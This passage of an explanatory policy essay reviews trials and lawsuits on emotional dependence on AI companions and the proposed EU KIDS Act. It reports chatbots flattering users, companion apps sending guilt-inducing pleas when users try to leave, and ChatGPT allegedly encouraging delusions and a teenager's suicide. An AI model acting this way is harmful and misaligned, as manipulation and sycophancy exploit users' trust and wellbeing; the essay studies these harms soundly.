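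The result is somewhat at odds with the finding that personal topics slightly reduced dependence. Perhaps people can come to think of an AI as a good listener without feeling they need it. Shi and colleagues think the shift reinforces itself, because each good experience makes people more likely to choose the AI next time. They also acknowledge that people's stated preferences may not match what they do after a bad day.

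### Two weeks without AI

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the effects of regular use directly by having 625 American ChatGPT users give up AI assistants. One group stopped for 14 days and the other for one day, and a browser extension blocked the main services.

Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the group that stopped for two weeks. A change of that size would move someone in the middle of the group past about 4% of the others. Two weeks after the trial ended, the difference was 0.16. The people who stopped also saw others in person more often, but their emotional state and general wellbeing did not change measurably.

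Emotional attachment probably does not explain this result, because 84% of participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity. Some reported asking relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas instead of asking the chatbot. If this explains the result, an assistant can replace contact with other people even when its user feels no attachment to it. Daily time spent with AI made no difference to how much people benefited from stopping, but people who had held their accounts for longer benefited more.

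The results may be biased, partly because 26% of the people assigned to one day without AI dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14% of those assigned to two weeks. Participants also knew they had given up AI, and those who went two weeks without it may have expected to feel more sociable and answered accordingly.

The trial also suggests that most ordinary users can stop using AI assistants if they have a reason to. Of the 306 people assigned to give up AI for two weeks, 214 complied fully and completed the final survey, with an $80 bonus for doing so. But Zhao and colleagues recruited only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded the most dependent users.

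### What makes people attached

**Simulated affection.** Kirk and colleagues tested the effects of simulated affection by adjusting the internal activity of Llama 3.1, an AI model that anyone can download, to make it more or less "relationship-seeking". The warmest version joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and expressed interest in the user, while the coldest was formal and distant. The researchers randomly assigned each of the 2,028 adults from the survey to one of five versions, to emotional topics or British politics, and to a model with or without access to earlier conversations. Participants talked to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

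Compared with the cold versions, the warm ones increased sadness at the end of conversations by 6 points out of 100, the feeling of being understood by 10, and the intention to seek AI companionship in future by 6. The effects peaked at moderate warmth, and the warmest version put some people off. The researchers estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was a little over halfway from neutral to that peak.

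In the first session, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, while sadness at parting had grown. Addiction researchers distinguish liking something from wanting it, and Kirk and colleagues treat wanting the AI more while liking it less as an early sign of dependence. This pattern fitted 23% of participants. About one extra person showed it for every 23 who used a warm version instead of a cold one, or for every 11 when the conversations were also emotional. The pattern is a statistical profile, not a diagnosis, and the comparison is with a deliberately cold chatbot, which few companies would sell.

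Greater attachment did not worsen people's mental health on average. Emotional health differed by 0.00 standard deviations (±0.05) between users of the warm and cold versions, so the trial rules out all but very small average effects over a month. People who discussed emotional topics ended up slightly worse off than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations.

In a second part of the trial, 1,506 other people talked to the AI only once. Participants who had talked to it over a month were about twice as likely as this group to choose to say goodbye to it. The trial did not randomly assign people to the two parts, so this comparison cannot show that frequent use caused the difference. Goutbeek nevertheless describes the trial as if it had assigned some people to use AI more often.

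Sycophancy is the tendency of an AI model to agree with and flatter its user. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans. Three groups discussed personal matters with a sycophantic, a neutral or a challenging chatbot, and a fourth group had no chatbot. People with the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with real social contact at 5.51 out of 7, against 5.70 for people with the neutral one. The sycophantic chatbot's users also became almost as inclined to ask the AI for personal advice as to ask friends and family.

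They did not spend less time with other people, though, and their mood was no worse. Ibrahim and colleagues favour the explanation that the chatbot changed users' standard of comparison, so that after being told repeatedly that they were right, they found people who asked awkward questions less understanding. Users of the neutral chatbot felt that other humans understood them better than the AI did, by 0.56 points, but among users of the sycophantic chatbot this gap was only 0.13.

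The trial is good evidence that sycophancy has some effect, but the effect is small and the design made one easier to find. The researchers chose topics where the user might be about to do something unwise, because flattery matters most there. They had listed satisfaction as an exploratory measure, and on three of their four main measures the sycophantic chatbot did not differ significantly from the neutral one. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three styles unlabelled, and 55% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Companies that let users choose a style will therefore probably supply a lot of flattery.

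In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind trial, people's feelings of closeness to a chatbot depended more on repeated conversations than on whether the chatbot had personal information about them. The trial had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. Some chatbots received summaries of the earlier conversations, some received a profile drawn from a questionnaire, and some received no information about the user.

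The other trials also suggest that memory matters little. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, giving the AI access to past conversations made participants see it as slightly more of a friend, by 3 points out of 100, but had little effect on most other measures. In the sycophancy trial, people felt increasingly understood even though the chatbot did not remember earlier conversations. Shi and colleagues want regulators to limit memory in emotional conversations, and these results give that proposal little support. But a few weeks of stored conversations are very different from three years, and nobody has run a trial that long.

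**Pleas when a user tries to leave** are the most openly manipulative of the four. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested six companion apps by sending each 200 goodbyes. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, play the user for four exchanges and then sent a standard farewell. Across five of the apps, 37% of the replies were manipulative. Some made the user feel guilty, some hinted at something the user would miss, and some even described grabbing the user's arm. The rate ranged from 59% for PolyBuzz to 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, a wellbeing app called Flourish, produced no manipulative replies, so companies can evidently build companion apps without them.

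The researchers then tested the same kinds of message on 1,161 people who had just spent 15 minutes with a chatbot called Jessie. People stayed for an average of 16 seconds after an ordinary goodbye, 98 seconds after "before you go, I want to say one more thing", and 42 seconds after being told that Jessie existed solely for them and needed them. Curiosity and anger explained much of the extra conversation, but guilt and enjoyment did not. In a sample of the conversations that continued, three quarters of people repeated that they were leaving.

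The messages do work, but they keep people for only a minute or so. The experiment does not show that anyone became attached to Jessie, and in a further experiment such messages made people more inclined to abandon the app. Guilt may matter more in a relationship that has lasted for months. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) cites Replika users who felt guilt and shame about "abandoning" a companion. It suggests that these relationships are hard to leave partly because they have no natural end; a friend may move away or have a baby, but an app is there every night. The paper describes its account of causes as largely speculative, and no trial has yet tested this part of it.

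### Trials that found a benefit, or no harm

Chatbots can make people feel less lonely for a while. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uğuralp and colleagues, 2024) describes a week-long experiment in which people talked to an AI companion every day. Their loneliness was about 7.6 points lower on a 100-point scale after the sessions than before them, a larger benefit than they had expected. Loneliness also fell over the week among people who had no chatbot, perhaps because the researchers' daily check-ins felt like attention.

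The relief from talking to a chatbot does not seem to accumulate. Li's *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot* reports a trial with 296 first-term university students. For two weeks they either texted another student chosen at random, talked to a supportive chatbot called Sam, or wrote a short journal entry. According to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), only the students who texted another person became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. This is compatible with short-term relief, because a conversation with a chatbot can cheer someone up for a while without giving them more friends.

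Apps built to support mental health have done somewhat better. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a trial with students, found that the Flourish app supported positive feelings and resilience but made no difference to depression, anxiety or anger. Goutbeek also cites clinical studies in which people with depression, anxiety or eating disorders improved more with a therapy chatbot than on a waiting list. That comparison is fair for someone who would otherwise wait months, but it does not show that a chatbot is as good as a therapist.

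One trial casts doubt on the idea that companion apps are unusually addictive. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes an experiment in which people either talked to Replika or played word games for three weeks. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises what appears to be the same trial, with 183 participants. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than Replika. Replika could still be harmful, because people may confide in it in a way they would not in a word game. The researchers also assigned participants to Replika, and people who seek out a companion because they are lonely may react quite differently.

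### When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o

In 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT with a newer model. Users who had formed emotional bonds with the old model protested, and Goutbeek writes that the company brought it back within days. OpenAI later retired it. Replika had earlier removed erotic role-play from its app, then reversed the decision after users described reacting as if they had lost a partner.

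Participants in the MIT and OpenAI trial also used GPT-4o, and their average dependence was close to the bottom of the scale. The two observations are consistent if a small minority of users becomes strongly attached. In a trial of 981 people, that minority may be too few to change the average much, even though it can be a large number of people among all ChatGPT users.

The protests show that some people were attached to GPT-4o and that losing it upset them. They do not show how many people felt this way, because nobody drew a random sample and some of those who complained may simply have preferred GPT-4o's writing. They also do not show that the attachment had been bad for anyone before OpenAI withdrew the model. The trial by Kirk and colleagues tested a milder version of this loss under controlled conditions. Participants' sadness at parting rose mainly in the last week, when they were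 about to lose daily access to their chatbot.

### Why patients are missing from the evidence

Most of these trials recruited ordinary adults or students. The people most at risk are probably those who already have depression or another illness, and Goutbeek argues that EU law makes it hard to study them. Patients can confide in ChatGPT without the medical-device rules applying, because OpenAI does not sell it as a treatment. But if a hospital gave ChatGPT to the same patients to study its effect on their depression, it would count as a medical device.

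The hospital would then have to meet requirements meant for makers of medical devices, even though it did not build the chatbot and cannot inspect it. OpenAI has little reason to help, since doing so would help show that its general-purpose assistant is a medical product. Perversely, a depressed man may use the chatbot alone every night, but his psychiatrist cannot easily run a proper trial to find out whether it is making him worse.

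Goutbeek's claim that this "structurally" blocks the evidence regulators need may be too strong. Researchers might avoid the problem by recording how patients already use chatbots, or by asking some of them to stop, as Zhao and colleagues did with healthy users. Neither design prescribes the chatbot as a treatment. The rules are also there for a good reason, since giving suicidal patients an untested chatbot in a trial could lead to a death. A special procedure for studying products that patients already use would solve much of the problem.

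### What a court can do with an average

If the man with the CV sued, the trial by Kirk and colleagues would help with part of his case. A company that knew about the trial could hardly claim that nobody could have foreseen attachment, and the results suggest that a less affectionate design would have reduced it. His lawyer might also cite Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2026), who argue in *Affective AI Safety* that emotional harm builds up over weeks or months and that tests of single replies are not designed to detect it. On this view, a careful company would test its chatbot over a longer period.

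Causation is much harder. A civil court generally asks whether the defendant's conduct is more likely than not to have caused the harm. The trial's figures imply that roughly 25 in every 100 people who used a warm chatbot showed the dependency pattern, against roughly 21 in every 100 who used a cold one. So if the man shows the pattern, he is much more likely to be one of the 21 who would have shown it anyway than one of the extra four. The chance that the warmth made the difference is about one in six. For people who also had emotional conversations, the figures are roughly 27 and 18, and the chance rises to one in three, which is still not enough. (This assumes that he resembles the average participant and that warmth did not protect anybody.)

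He would therefore need evidence about himself. His messages might show that he tried to leave and the chatbot talked him out of it, or that he stopped calling his brother only after the conversations became affectionate. A psychiatrist could say whether his earlier unemployment and loneliness were enough to explain his condition. The trial's results would make this evidence more believable but could not replace it.

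The company cannot clear itself by citing averages either. The average effect on emotional health could be zero because the chatbot affected no one, or because it helped many people slightly and harmed a few badly. The lawsuits over deaths concern those few, and a month-long trial with a general sample and welfare checks is unlikely to include many people like them.

Averages are more useful to a regulator, who can act without an injured claimant, but these effects are small. Six points more sadness at the end of a conversation, or a fifth of a point less satisfaction with one's friends, is far less than the significant harm that Article 5 requires.

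## Court and regulator cases over Character.AI, ChatGPT and Replika

The first prominent lawsuit over an AI companion began in October 2024, before most of these trials had reported results. It concerned one boy, so it did not depend on an average effect across users. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, had died by suicide that February after months of talking to chatbots on Character.AI, an app whose users chat with fictional characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, which runs the app, its two founders, and Google, where the founders had worked.

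Garcia alleged that her son had become attached to a chatbot modelled on a character from *Game of Thrones*, that he had withdrawn from ordinary life, and that the company had released the app to teenagers despite knowing the dangers. These allegations repeatedly describe dependence, and *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, by the law professor Eric Goldman, treats the case as one of a growing number about online addiction. But Garcia sued over her son's death. The law may apply to these products only when a case involves a death, a child's data or a false claim, and never because of dependence itself.

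Her claims included product liability, negligence, wrongful death and a breach of Florida's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, according to *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech*. Strict product liability, unlike negligence, does not require proof that the maker of a defective product was careless. The deceptive-practices claim concerned characters that passed themselves off as real people or qualified therapists.

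### A chatbot as a product

Character Technologies asked the court to dismiss the case before hearing any evidence. Judge Anne Conway refused most of that request on 21 May 2025, according to Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025). At that stage a judge assumes the facts in the complaint are true and asks whether they would give the claimant a legal case, so Conway did not find that the app was defective or that it had caused the boy's death.

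The judge did allow Garcia to treat the app as a product, which English law probably would not do for software on its own. She allowed this only for defects in the app's design, not for the ideas its characters expressed. Failing to check users' ages is clearly a matter of design, while a character's cruel remark looks more like an idea.

Simulated affection is hard to place on either side of this line. A user experiences it only as words, but Kirk and colleagues could turn a model's warmth up or down, which makes it look like a setting an engineer chooses. A claimant suing over dependence would have to persuade a court that it is one.

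The company's main defence was the US First Amendment, which protects free speech. AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct* sets out two parts of the argument. The company said chatbots deserved the same protection as films, songs and games, since courts had repeatedly dismissed claims that those had led someone to suicide. It also said its users had a right to receive the chatbots' words, and that a win for Garcia would violate that right, partly because she wanted the court to order changes to how the chatbots worked.

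Conway replied that the defendants had not explained "why words strung together by an LLM are speech", as quoted by Futurism. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI model behind these chatbots.) She said that she was not prepared to hold that chatbot output was speech "at this stage", which some headlines misreported as a ruling that it is not speech. According to Cheddar's *Judge rejects arguments that AI chatbots have free speech rights*, she let the company rely on its users' right to receive the output. The company could have argued again later that the output was speech.

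FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case summary from a free-speech group, calls the judge's analysis cursory. The criticism has some merit, because many earlier cases supported the company and the question will affect every chatbot maker. But the ruling does not bind other judges, and no appeal court reviewed it. A defendant has no automatic right to an immediate appeal when a judge refuses to dismiss a case, and this one settled before trial.

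Conway dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. Because this claim deals most directly with emotional harm, its failure seems to support the suspicion that the law does not easily capture emotional dependence. However, Futurism points out that the claim is difficult to prove when the person who allegedly suffered the distress is dead. A living user might do better, but would have to show outrageous conduct that was intentional or reckless, and a chatbot that is merely too agreeable probably does not meet that standard.

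### Settlement and bankruptcy

Character.AI agreed in January 2026 to settle lawsuits over teenagers' mental health, according to AI Productivity. KPRC AM 950's *Character.AI Files For Bankruptcy, Disney To Buy Assets For $20 Million* (2026) mentions a mediated settlement with the boy's family. The terms are not public. Settling may well have been best for the families, who avoided years of litigation and the risk of losing, but it did less for everyone else because it sets no precedent and leaves open whether the app was defective.

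On 12 October 2026 Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware under Chapter 11, which lets a company keep operating while it reorganises or sells itself. It had more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. The chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). The lawsuits only partly explain the bankruptcy. A court filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) puts high costs first and "potential litigation related liabilities" second.

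Bankruptcy automatically pauses most lawsuits against a company. A family with an unsettled claim generally has to file it with the bankruptcy court and wait for payment alongside suppliers and other creditors. The company also asked to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Morgan Lewis' *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* (2026) describes such sales as a common tool that courts allow under certain conditions. The buyer pays more for an app without old lawsuits, and people with old claims seek payment from the sale money instead. The new owner would still be responsible for any harm it causes after the sale.

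Character.AI may not have enough money to pay everyone it owes. A company called Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won the December auction for the app with a bid of more than $32 million, but only $24.7 million of that is cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney is paying another $20 million, mainly for a permanent licence to some of Character.AI's intellectual property. The cash and Disney's payment total $44.7 million, which is less than Character.AI owed when it filed for bankruptcy, and legal fees for the bankruptcy will reduce that total. Families could still be paid, because the buyer may take over some of the debts and insurance may cover some of the claims. They could also pursue Google, which is not bankrupt and which Conway had kept in Garcia's case for its alleged role in developing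 the app.

### The sale of users' chats

In testimony to the US Senate in September 2025, Garcia (2025) warned of chatbot memory that "captures a psychiatric profile of our kids". A year later, Character.AI planned a bankruptcy sale that included the chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts, more than 2.1 million of which belonged to minors. It also planned to sell users' internet addresses and the risk scores it had given to people it flagged. In some of the chats, people discussed eating disorders and suicidal thoughts with characters posing as therapists.

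Character.AI's privacy policy told users it did not "sell personal information for monetary consideration". The first version of the deal, worth $10 million in cash, would not have required the buyer to follow that policy or delete data when users asked, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026). The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected in November. They argued that bankruptcy does not free a company from privacy law, including the federal rule requiring a parent's verified permission to share data about a child under 13.

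They also asked the judge to reject Smirks and Pangs as the lead bidder. Hong (2026) found in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that the company was formed one day before Character.AI selected it. According to Constantin (2026) in *Character.AI 'promised users they would never sell' data, AGs say*, the judge still approved the company after Character.AI disclosed that a New York investment firm, Octave Advisors, was behind it.

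The states got part of what they wanted. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company announced that no accounts or data of users under 18 would go to the buyer. This presumably depends on the age a user gave, so the chats of a 14-year-old who registered as 19 could still be transferred. For adults, the company said that the buyer is committed to its privacy standards. The court still has to approve the sale, and the hearing is due on 7 and 8 December 2026.

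The company says it wants to move the adult chats so that users can keep their accounts, characters and histories. This would benefit attached users, since deleting everything would protect their privacy but take away their companions. The protests over GPT-4o suggest how some people would react to that loss. Asking each user would be the obvious compromise, but Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, reported that the original deal needed a court order allowing the transfer without asking users again. American bankruptcy law provides for an independent privacy ombudsman when a company wants to sell personal data against its own policy, but it has no similar procedure for selling a relationship that users depend on.

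### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI on 26 August for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). They allege that ChatGPT coached their son towards his death. They also say that OpenAI already had technology that blocks requests for copyrighted material and chose not to use it in conversations about self-harm. This comparison gives a court a specific precaution that the company could have taken, which claims about chatbots often lack.

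On the same day, OpenAI published a post about improving its safeguards, in which it acknowledged that they can become less reliable in long conversations. That supports the case for testing chatbots over longer periods.

OpenAI filed its defence in November, calling the death a tragedy but denying that ChatGPT had caused it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI said that the chatbot had directed the teenager to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it about suicidal thoughts that began several years before he first used it.

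The earlier suicidal thoughts are the stronger of these two points, but they may not defeat the claim. In California, a claimant generally has to show that the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, but not that it was the only one. OpenAI can argue from the 100 referrals that its safeguards worked as intended, while the family can argue that the system could have ended the conversation or alerted somebody each time it detected a crisis.

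Other families and users brought similar suits. On 30 January 2026, San Francisco judge Stephen Murphy coordinated them so that one court can deal with the questions they share. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) counts 12 cases, and Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counts 13. Murphy put the cases on hold until a trial judge was in place. His *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) is procedural and does not settle whether ChatGPT is a product or whether it harmed anyone. None of the cases seems to have reached trial by early December 2026.

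The suits concern GPT-4o, according to *Case Update*, a summary by the Tech Justice Law Project, which represents the Raines. Other users had begged OpenAI to bring the same model back. AI Productivity describes a central allegation, that OpenAI released the model despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic". If documents prove this, the families will find it much easier to show that the harm was foreseeable.

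In one of the coordinated cases, the victim was not the user. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, and her estate alleges that ChatGPT encouraged his delusions. His estate brought a separate suit, which OpenAI failed to stop, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

### The Italian fine and the American complaint over Replika

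In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered Luka, the American company behind Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data. It acted out of concern for children and emotionally vulnerable people, not in response to a death. In April 2025 it fined Luka €5 million.

The Garante imposed the fine under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It found that Luka had not identified a valid legal basis for using people's data, that its privacy notice was inadequate, and that it had no effective way to check ages, although Luka said the app was not for minors. These are a regulator's findings, whereas Garcia's and the Raines' claims remain allegations.

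The Garante did not have to prove that Replika had harmed any user. It intervened partly because of users' emotional vulnerability, but the rules Luka broke were not about that. This limits what the fine can achieve, because Luka could fix all three problems and still offer adults a companion that is just as hard to leave.

The American complaint dealt with dependence more directly. In January 2025 the Tech Justice Law Project and two youth advocacy groups, the Young People's Alliance and Encode, asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to investigate Replika. They alleged that Luka had used fake testimonials and misrepresented scientific research on the app's benefits. They also alleged that Luka designed the companions to make users emotionally dependent and prompted users to pay for upgrades during emotionally charged conversations.

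The complaint relied on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans deceptive and unfair business practices. The allegations about testimonials and research fit the ban on deception well, because the FTC can compare an advertisement with the facts. Encouraging dependence would more naturally count as an unfair practice, one that causes substantial injury which consumers cannot reasonably avoid and which benefits do not outweigh. Under the FTC's 1980 policy statement on unfairness, a small harm to a large number of people can be substantial, which would help a case about diffuse harm, but emotional impact will not ordinarily make a practice unfair. The three groups could answer that users lost money on upgrades, but the case would then address financial loss rather than dependence.

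Anyone can send the FTC a complaint, but the agency does not have to respond. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including Character Technologies and OpenAI but not Luka, to provide information about their AI companions. The orders are part of a study, so they are not a finding that any company broke the law.

### Lawsuits by adults who are alive

The best evidence against the suspicion about dependence comes from lesser-known plaintiffs in the coordinated ChatGPT cases. Allan Brooks, a Canadian, says ChatGPT convinced him over several weeks that he had made a major mathematical discovery. Jacob Irwin, from Wisconsin, says it encouraged his delusion about faster-than-light travel and that he ended up in hospital. Both men are living adults. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) confirms that the cases include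 claims of psychological harm to the plaintiffs themselves.

So a case does not require a death, but these men are not suing over dependence alone. They allege delusions and, in Irwin's case, time in hospital, which are injuries that a doctor can diagnose and a jury can award damages for. Dependence is part of how they say the injury happened. *California Cases to Watch in 2026* reports that the plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of releasing a sycophantic, manipulative and "addictive" chatbot, and quotes a lawyer who considers this type of litigation untested. If one of them wins on that theory, addictive design would count as a defect, but a later claimant would still need to show an injury, so the man with the CV, who has no diagnosis, would probably still lose.

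A state can sue without an injured plaintiff, so its suits could come closer to addressing emotional dependence. Kentucky sued Character Technologies in January 2026 and is seeking a permanent injunction, civil penalties and the company's profits, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*. An injunction could in principle change the features that make people attached. But the case is about children and consumer protection, so a win would not necessarily help lonely adults. In December 2025, 42 attorneys general wrote to AI companies demanding safeguards against "sycophantic and delusional outputs". The letter came closer to describing the problem for adults, but it was only a warning.

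Bankruptcy does not generally stop a state from enforcing its consumer laws, although it limits the state's ability to collect money. Kentucky's harder problem is that Character Technologies is about to sell the app, and an order against the company would not change anything for users once it no longer owns the app. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that the states had already told the bankruptcy court in October that any sale must deal with the outstanding safety issues. Unless the judge makes safeguards a condition of the sale, the states may have to start again with the new owner.

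## The EU KIDS Act and other laws written against emotional dependence

Lawsuits such as Kentucky's deal with one company at a time, while legislators can write rules for every AI companion in advance. On 17 September 2026 the European Commission proposed the KIDS Act, a law to protect children online across the EU. (KIDS stands for "Keeping Internet Digital Spaces", according to the Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act*.) The Act would limit how children under 15 can open accounts on certain social media and video platforms. Article 14, which covers chatbots, would explicitly require companies to avoid creating emotional dependence.

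The Act is still a proposal. The European Parliament and member state governments both have to approve it, and they may well change the wording.

### What Article 14 would require

Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, describes the main duties:

- **Design.** Providers must avoid features and behaviours that simulate personal relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies".
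- **Memory.** By default, a chatbot may not use what it learned from a minor's earlier conversations in later ones, except where safety requires it.
- **Risk.** Providers must assess the risks before release and keep monitoring them afterwards. Micro and small companies are exempt from the monitoring.
- **Placement.** A social network, video platform or game with a built-in chatbot may not switch it on automatically, display it prominently or encourage minors to use it. Opting out must be easy.

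These duties cover both AI companions and what the proposal calls "general conversational chatbots", if minors can use them. Roeingh finds it hard to predict which category a chatbot will fall into, but the same duties apply to both. Article 14 would probably cover ChatGPT whatever OpenAI called it. This is an improvement on the British rules for medical devices, which a company can often avoid by marketing its chatbot as "emotional support".

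Galissaire (2026) explains in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU’s Digital Rulebook?* that the duties apply to each user until the provider has established through age assurance that the user is over 18. A child who types in a false year of birth would presumably still be protected. The authorities that supervise the AI Act would enforce Article 14, so the EU would not need a new regulator. But the same feature could also fall under data protection or consumer law, and several authorities would then have to coordinate.

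Exempting small companies from monitoring looks like a mistake. EU law generally counts a company as small if it has fewer than 50 staff and a turnover of no more than €10 million, but a company with 30 employees can run a companion app that reaches a great many children. Dependence develops over months, so monitoring after release is the duty most likely to detect it.

### A companion that says it missed a child

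Suppose a 12-year-old girl tells an AI companion on Monday that nobody sat with her at lunch. On Tuesday it says it missed her and asks whether lunch went any better. Over the following weeks it promises that it will always be there, and when she complains about her mother, it invites her to talk whenever she feels misunderstood. Roeingh uses a similar example to show how messages that look harmless one at a time can add up to a relationship that a child relies on. The greeting is realistic, since *AI Companions Are Not Your Teen's Friend*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes companions that apologise for nagging and say they did it because they missed the user.

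The greeting clearly simulates a relationship, since software does not miss anyone between conversations. It is much harder to say whether it is likely to create dependence. If the girl looks forward to these chats, tells the companion her secrets and still goes to her cousin's house on Saturday, she is attached to it, and Article 14 does not ban that. If she stays at home on Saturday because the companion has said it gets lonely, she is dependent by almost any definition. Roeingh places the grey area at the point where regular use turns into reliance, for example when a companion acts upset when the child leaves, presents itself as irreplaceable or draws the child away from other people. The same design may also affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently.

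The provider has to make this judgement before release, when it can examine only the design and cannot know what any child will do on Saturday. The greeting is the same in both versions of the story, so the provider cannot tell from it which one will happen.

A provider might have evidence like the trial by Kirk and colleagues, in which warmth produced an early sign of dependence in about one extra adult in 23. If 100,000 children used the companion and reacted as the adults did, about 4,300 more of them would show that sign, so the design would almost certainly make some children dependent, even though one in 23 does not sound "likely" for any particular child.

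The second reading of "likely" makes more sense for a safety rule, since a car seat that failed one child in 23 would not be considered safe. Applied strictly, however, it would ban every friendly chatbot, because among 100,000 children at least one will become dependent on almost anything. A regulator will therefore need to decide what rate of dependence is too high, which the quoted wording does not specify.

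Even so, the test should be easier to meet than the one in Article 5 of the AI Act, because a regulator would not have to show manipulation or significant harm.

Another gap Roeingh sees is that Article 14 does not expressly address how companies train their models, although training can make a model warm and agreeable without anyone having designed it to be a friend. This may matter less than he suggests, because the duty requires companies to prevent certain behaviour by the system, whatever caused it. The gap is more serious for a small app built on another company's model, since the app's developers may be unable to retrain it.

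### Why dependence is hard to define

Psychologists disagree about whether "dependence" is the right word for people's relationships with AI. Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intimacy*, point out that people do not usually call comparable human relationships dependent. A teenager may text her best friend 50 times a day and be miserable when the friend moves away, and few people would want the law to intervene. Nobody knows how common true dependence is, but Fraser and colleagues still favour regulation because the lawsuits over deaths and breakdowns describe extreme dependence and isolation.

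A teenager's best friend has no commercial reason to keep the teenager texting, and she gets tired, disagrees and has other friends. A company can adjust how much its AI companion flatters a child and measure whether the child stays longer. This is a good reason for a law to define the banned conduct by what the company builds, and to rely less on a diagnosis of the child.

*Ethical and Legal complexities of regulating companion chatbots* points out that some vulnerabilities emerge during the relationship with the chatbot. The girl may have been a fairly cheerful 12-year-old when she installed the app. Laws that protect fixed groups, such as children or people with a disability, do not easily cover someone who becomes vulnerable over months of use. The paper calls for a dedicated theory of harm for companions, which would be useful, but regulators can't wait for one.

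The Commission's descriptions leave some doubt about how strict Article 14 is meant to be. Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said chatbots could no longer act as "human friends" to minors. Roeingh reads the proposal as not banning companionship itself. The difference matters to a company planning a homework assistant with a friendly personality. In *Feedback on the Proposed EU KIDS Act* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, supports covering general chatbots but wants clearly defined, independently verified protections.

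### Memory as a hook and as a safeguard

The limit on memory would change the Tuesday greeting more reliably than the rule on dependence. The companion could no longer ask about lunch, but it could still say it had missed her. According to Roeingh, the proposal's explanatory notes justify the limit on the grounds that persistent memory lets a system accumulate sensitive information about a child and can reinforce harmful patterns over time. A bill by the Italian MP Giulia Pastorella takes the same approach. Dawn's *Love, not bots* sums up the bill's logic as saying that nobody can build a relationship without memory.

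That idea is plausible, and memory may matter more to children than it did to the adults in the trials. But the evidence against simulated affection is currently stronger.

Forgetting can also be dangerous. Suppose the girl writes on Monday night that she wants to die, and on Tuesday that she is tired of everything. A chatbot with no memory of Monday might offer her tips on managing homework. The safety exception exists for this case, and it seems essential.

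It is also difficult to limit. "Did anyone sit with you today?" could be a sensible check on an isolated child, or the kind of personal question that brings her back every afternoon. And a company cannot know in advance which conversations will matter for safety, so it has a reason to store all of them. The rule restricts how a chatbot uses a child's secrets in later conversations, but the company might still keep them.

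Monitoring for dependence also requires some history, because no single conversation shows that a child has stopped seeing her friends. One solution would be for a separate safety system to read past conversations and raise an alarm, while the chatbot starts each day with no memory of them unless there is an alarm. The child would lose some convenience, for instance when she wants help with the same essay two days running.

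### How other laws define the same harm

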